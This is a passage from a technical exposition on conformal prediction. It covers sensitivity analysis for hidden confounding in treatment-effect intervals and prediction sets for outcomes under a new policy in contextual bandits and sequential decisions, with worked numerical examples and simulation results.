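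Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, assume that among people with the same inputs, knowing the hidden cause changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, a patient whose propensity is 50% may have a true chance of treatment anywhere from 33% to 67%.

This limit also restricts how much Y(1) can differ between untreated and treated people with the same inputs. The ratio r of the two densities lies between 1/Γ and Γ at every outcome. Everyone is either treated or untreated, so the weight for predicting Y(1) in the whole population is

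w = P(T = 1) × (1 + r × (1 − e(x))/e(x)).

Setting r to 1/Γ and Γ gives the lowest and highest possible weights. When Γ = 2, these weights for the two groups are as follows.

| Group | Propensity | Weight with no hidden causes | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 5 | 2.75 | 9.5 |

The range is much wider for hard cases because doctors leave nine in ten of them untreated, and those patients' response to treatment is unknown.

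The method then assumes the worst, like the earlier one for a likelihood ratio known only within a range. Let L be the total of the lowest weights for calibration scores up to a candidate threshold t, and U the total of the highest weights for scores above t and for the new case. The threshold is the smallest score for which L/(L + U) is at least 1 − α. In a large sample, with t between 1 and 2, the averages per calibration example are

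L = 0.9 × 0.528 + 0.1 × 2.75 × t/2 and U = 0.1 × 9.5 × (1 − t/2).

With α = 0.1, this gives t = 1.83 instead of 1.6.

The old threshold of 1.6 misses 20% of treated hard cases. If a hidden cause makes high scores 9.5/5 = 1.9 times as common among all hard cases as among treated ones, the old threshold misses 38% of all hard cases, and overall coverage falls to 81%. The new threshold covers at least 92% under any hidden cause of strength 2, and 96% if there is none. A threshold of 1.79 would be enough, but the method gives a larger one because it lets every weight take its extreme value at once, even though the weights must average 5 among hard cases and 0.56 in the other group. Jin and colleagues describe how to remove this excess but do not develop the procedure.

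Unlike an f-divergence ball, this approach limits the change at each input and leaves the known shift in the inputs unrestricted. In simulations with a nearly worst-case hidden cause and Γ up to 5, coverage stayed above the target in every setting, while intervals that ignored the hidden cause had coverage below it. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) independently arrived at an equivalent algorithm.

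Users can also report how much hidden confounding a conclusion can withstand. A person's Γ-value is the smallest Γ at which the interval for their effect includes zero. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that when an interval excludes a given effect, either the effect really lies outside it or the confounding is at least as strong as assumed. A third possibility is that the interval missed the effect by chance.

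In data based on the same schools programme, Jin and colleagues found evidence of a positive effect for 19.6% of treated students at Γ = 1, 6.8% at Γ = 2 and 3.5% at Γ = 3. The guarantee allows false findings for up to 10% of all treated students, so it alone does not rule out that every finding at Γ = 2 was false. This seems unlikely, because none of the findings were false in simulations where the effect varied between people. When Lei and Candès treated both outcomes as missing in these data, they found evidence of positive effects only at coverage targets below about 75%.

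The user must still choose Γ. Jin and colleagues hoped that a small experiment might help set it. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that experimental data can give only a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding, so an experiment may show that Γ = 2 is too small but not that it is large enough.

### Predicting outcomes under a new policy

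A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each input, possibly at random. A website, for example, may use a policy to choose what to show each visitor, and log both the choice and the visitor's response. Before changing the policy, the owner may want a prediction set for each visitor's response under the new one. Ignorability is more plausible here than in medicine, because a program chose the actions using only the inputs it received. The owner can also look up the probability of each action.

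Changing the policy leaves the inputs alone but changes the distribution of outcomes given the input. It is therefore a conditional shift, but one that the user can calculate. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, weight each calibration example by

w(x, y) = (probability of y given x under the new policy) / (probability of y given x under the old policy).

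Suppose a clinic gives drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%, and plans to reverse these shares. Half of patients recover on A and 90% on B. The recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% under the old policy and 82% under the new one. The weight is 0.82/0.58 = 1.41 for a patient who recovered and 0.18/0.42 = 0.43 for one who did not. These weights vary much less than the ratios of the action probabilities, which are 0.25 for A and 4 for B. But calculating them requires both recovery rates, so this method needs a model of the outcome for each action. As with label shift, the weight depends on the unknown outcome, so the user must test each candidate outcome separately.

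Taufiq and colleagues ran a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration examples and a 90% target. The table gives averages over 10 runs for the largest change of policy.

| Method | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 9.0 |
| Intervals taken directly from the outcome model | 87% | 8.3 |
| Importance sampling, with one interval for all inputs | 94% | 43.1 |
| A conformal interval for each action, then their union | 96% | 11.4 |
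| Estimated outcome weights | 91% | 10.0 |
| True outcome weights | 90% | 9.6 |

Using the outcome model only to compute the weights worked better than relying on its intervals. However, this method is not doubly robust, because estimating the outcome quantiles under the new policy also requires accurate weights.

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids the outcome model. For each logged case, the method draws an artificial action with probability proportional to the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. It keeps the case only if the drawn action matches the real one. In the clinic, this keeps 5.9% of the cases on A and 94.1% of those on B, which is only 23.5% of the log. The kept cases are 20% A and 80% B, as under the new policy.

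If the policies depend on the inputs x, the share of cases that subsampling keeps varies with x, so the kept cases have a covariate shift. The correct weight for this shift is the sum of the probability ratios over all actions. If the user knows the old policy, coverage is exact in finite samples for any distribution of outcomes. In a simulation, the outcome-weighted method lost coverage when its outcome model was wrong, but the subsampling method did not. On data from an experiment on a video app with two million daily users, four versions of the subsampling method had coverage of 89.6% to 91.0%, against a target of 90%. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on this kind of subsampling to guarantee coverage for a chosen share of calibration sets.

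Sequences of decisions are much harder. If the clinic makes five such choices in a row for each patient, a record is useful only if all five artificial actions match the real ones. That keeps 0.235⁵ of the records, or about 72 of 100,000. Another version keeps every record and weights it by its probability ratio. After five choices, the ratios range from 0.001 to 1,024, and the effective sample size is about 276. This is consistent with simulations by Zhang and colleagues, in which the weighted version did much better than subsampling when few cases remained. With three to five decisions, their methods generally kept their coverage but used the data inefficiently. They note that the exponential loss of data is unavoidable without further assumptions.

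*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) studies sequences with no fixed end. It limits the weights to a window of k steps and relies on a learned distribution of returns for the steps after that. A large k again makes the weights highly variable and hard to estimate, while a small k makes the method depend more on the learned distribution. The coverage guarantee holds only in large samples and weakens with errors in the estimated weights.
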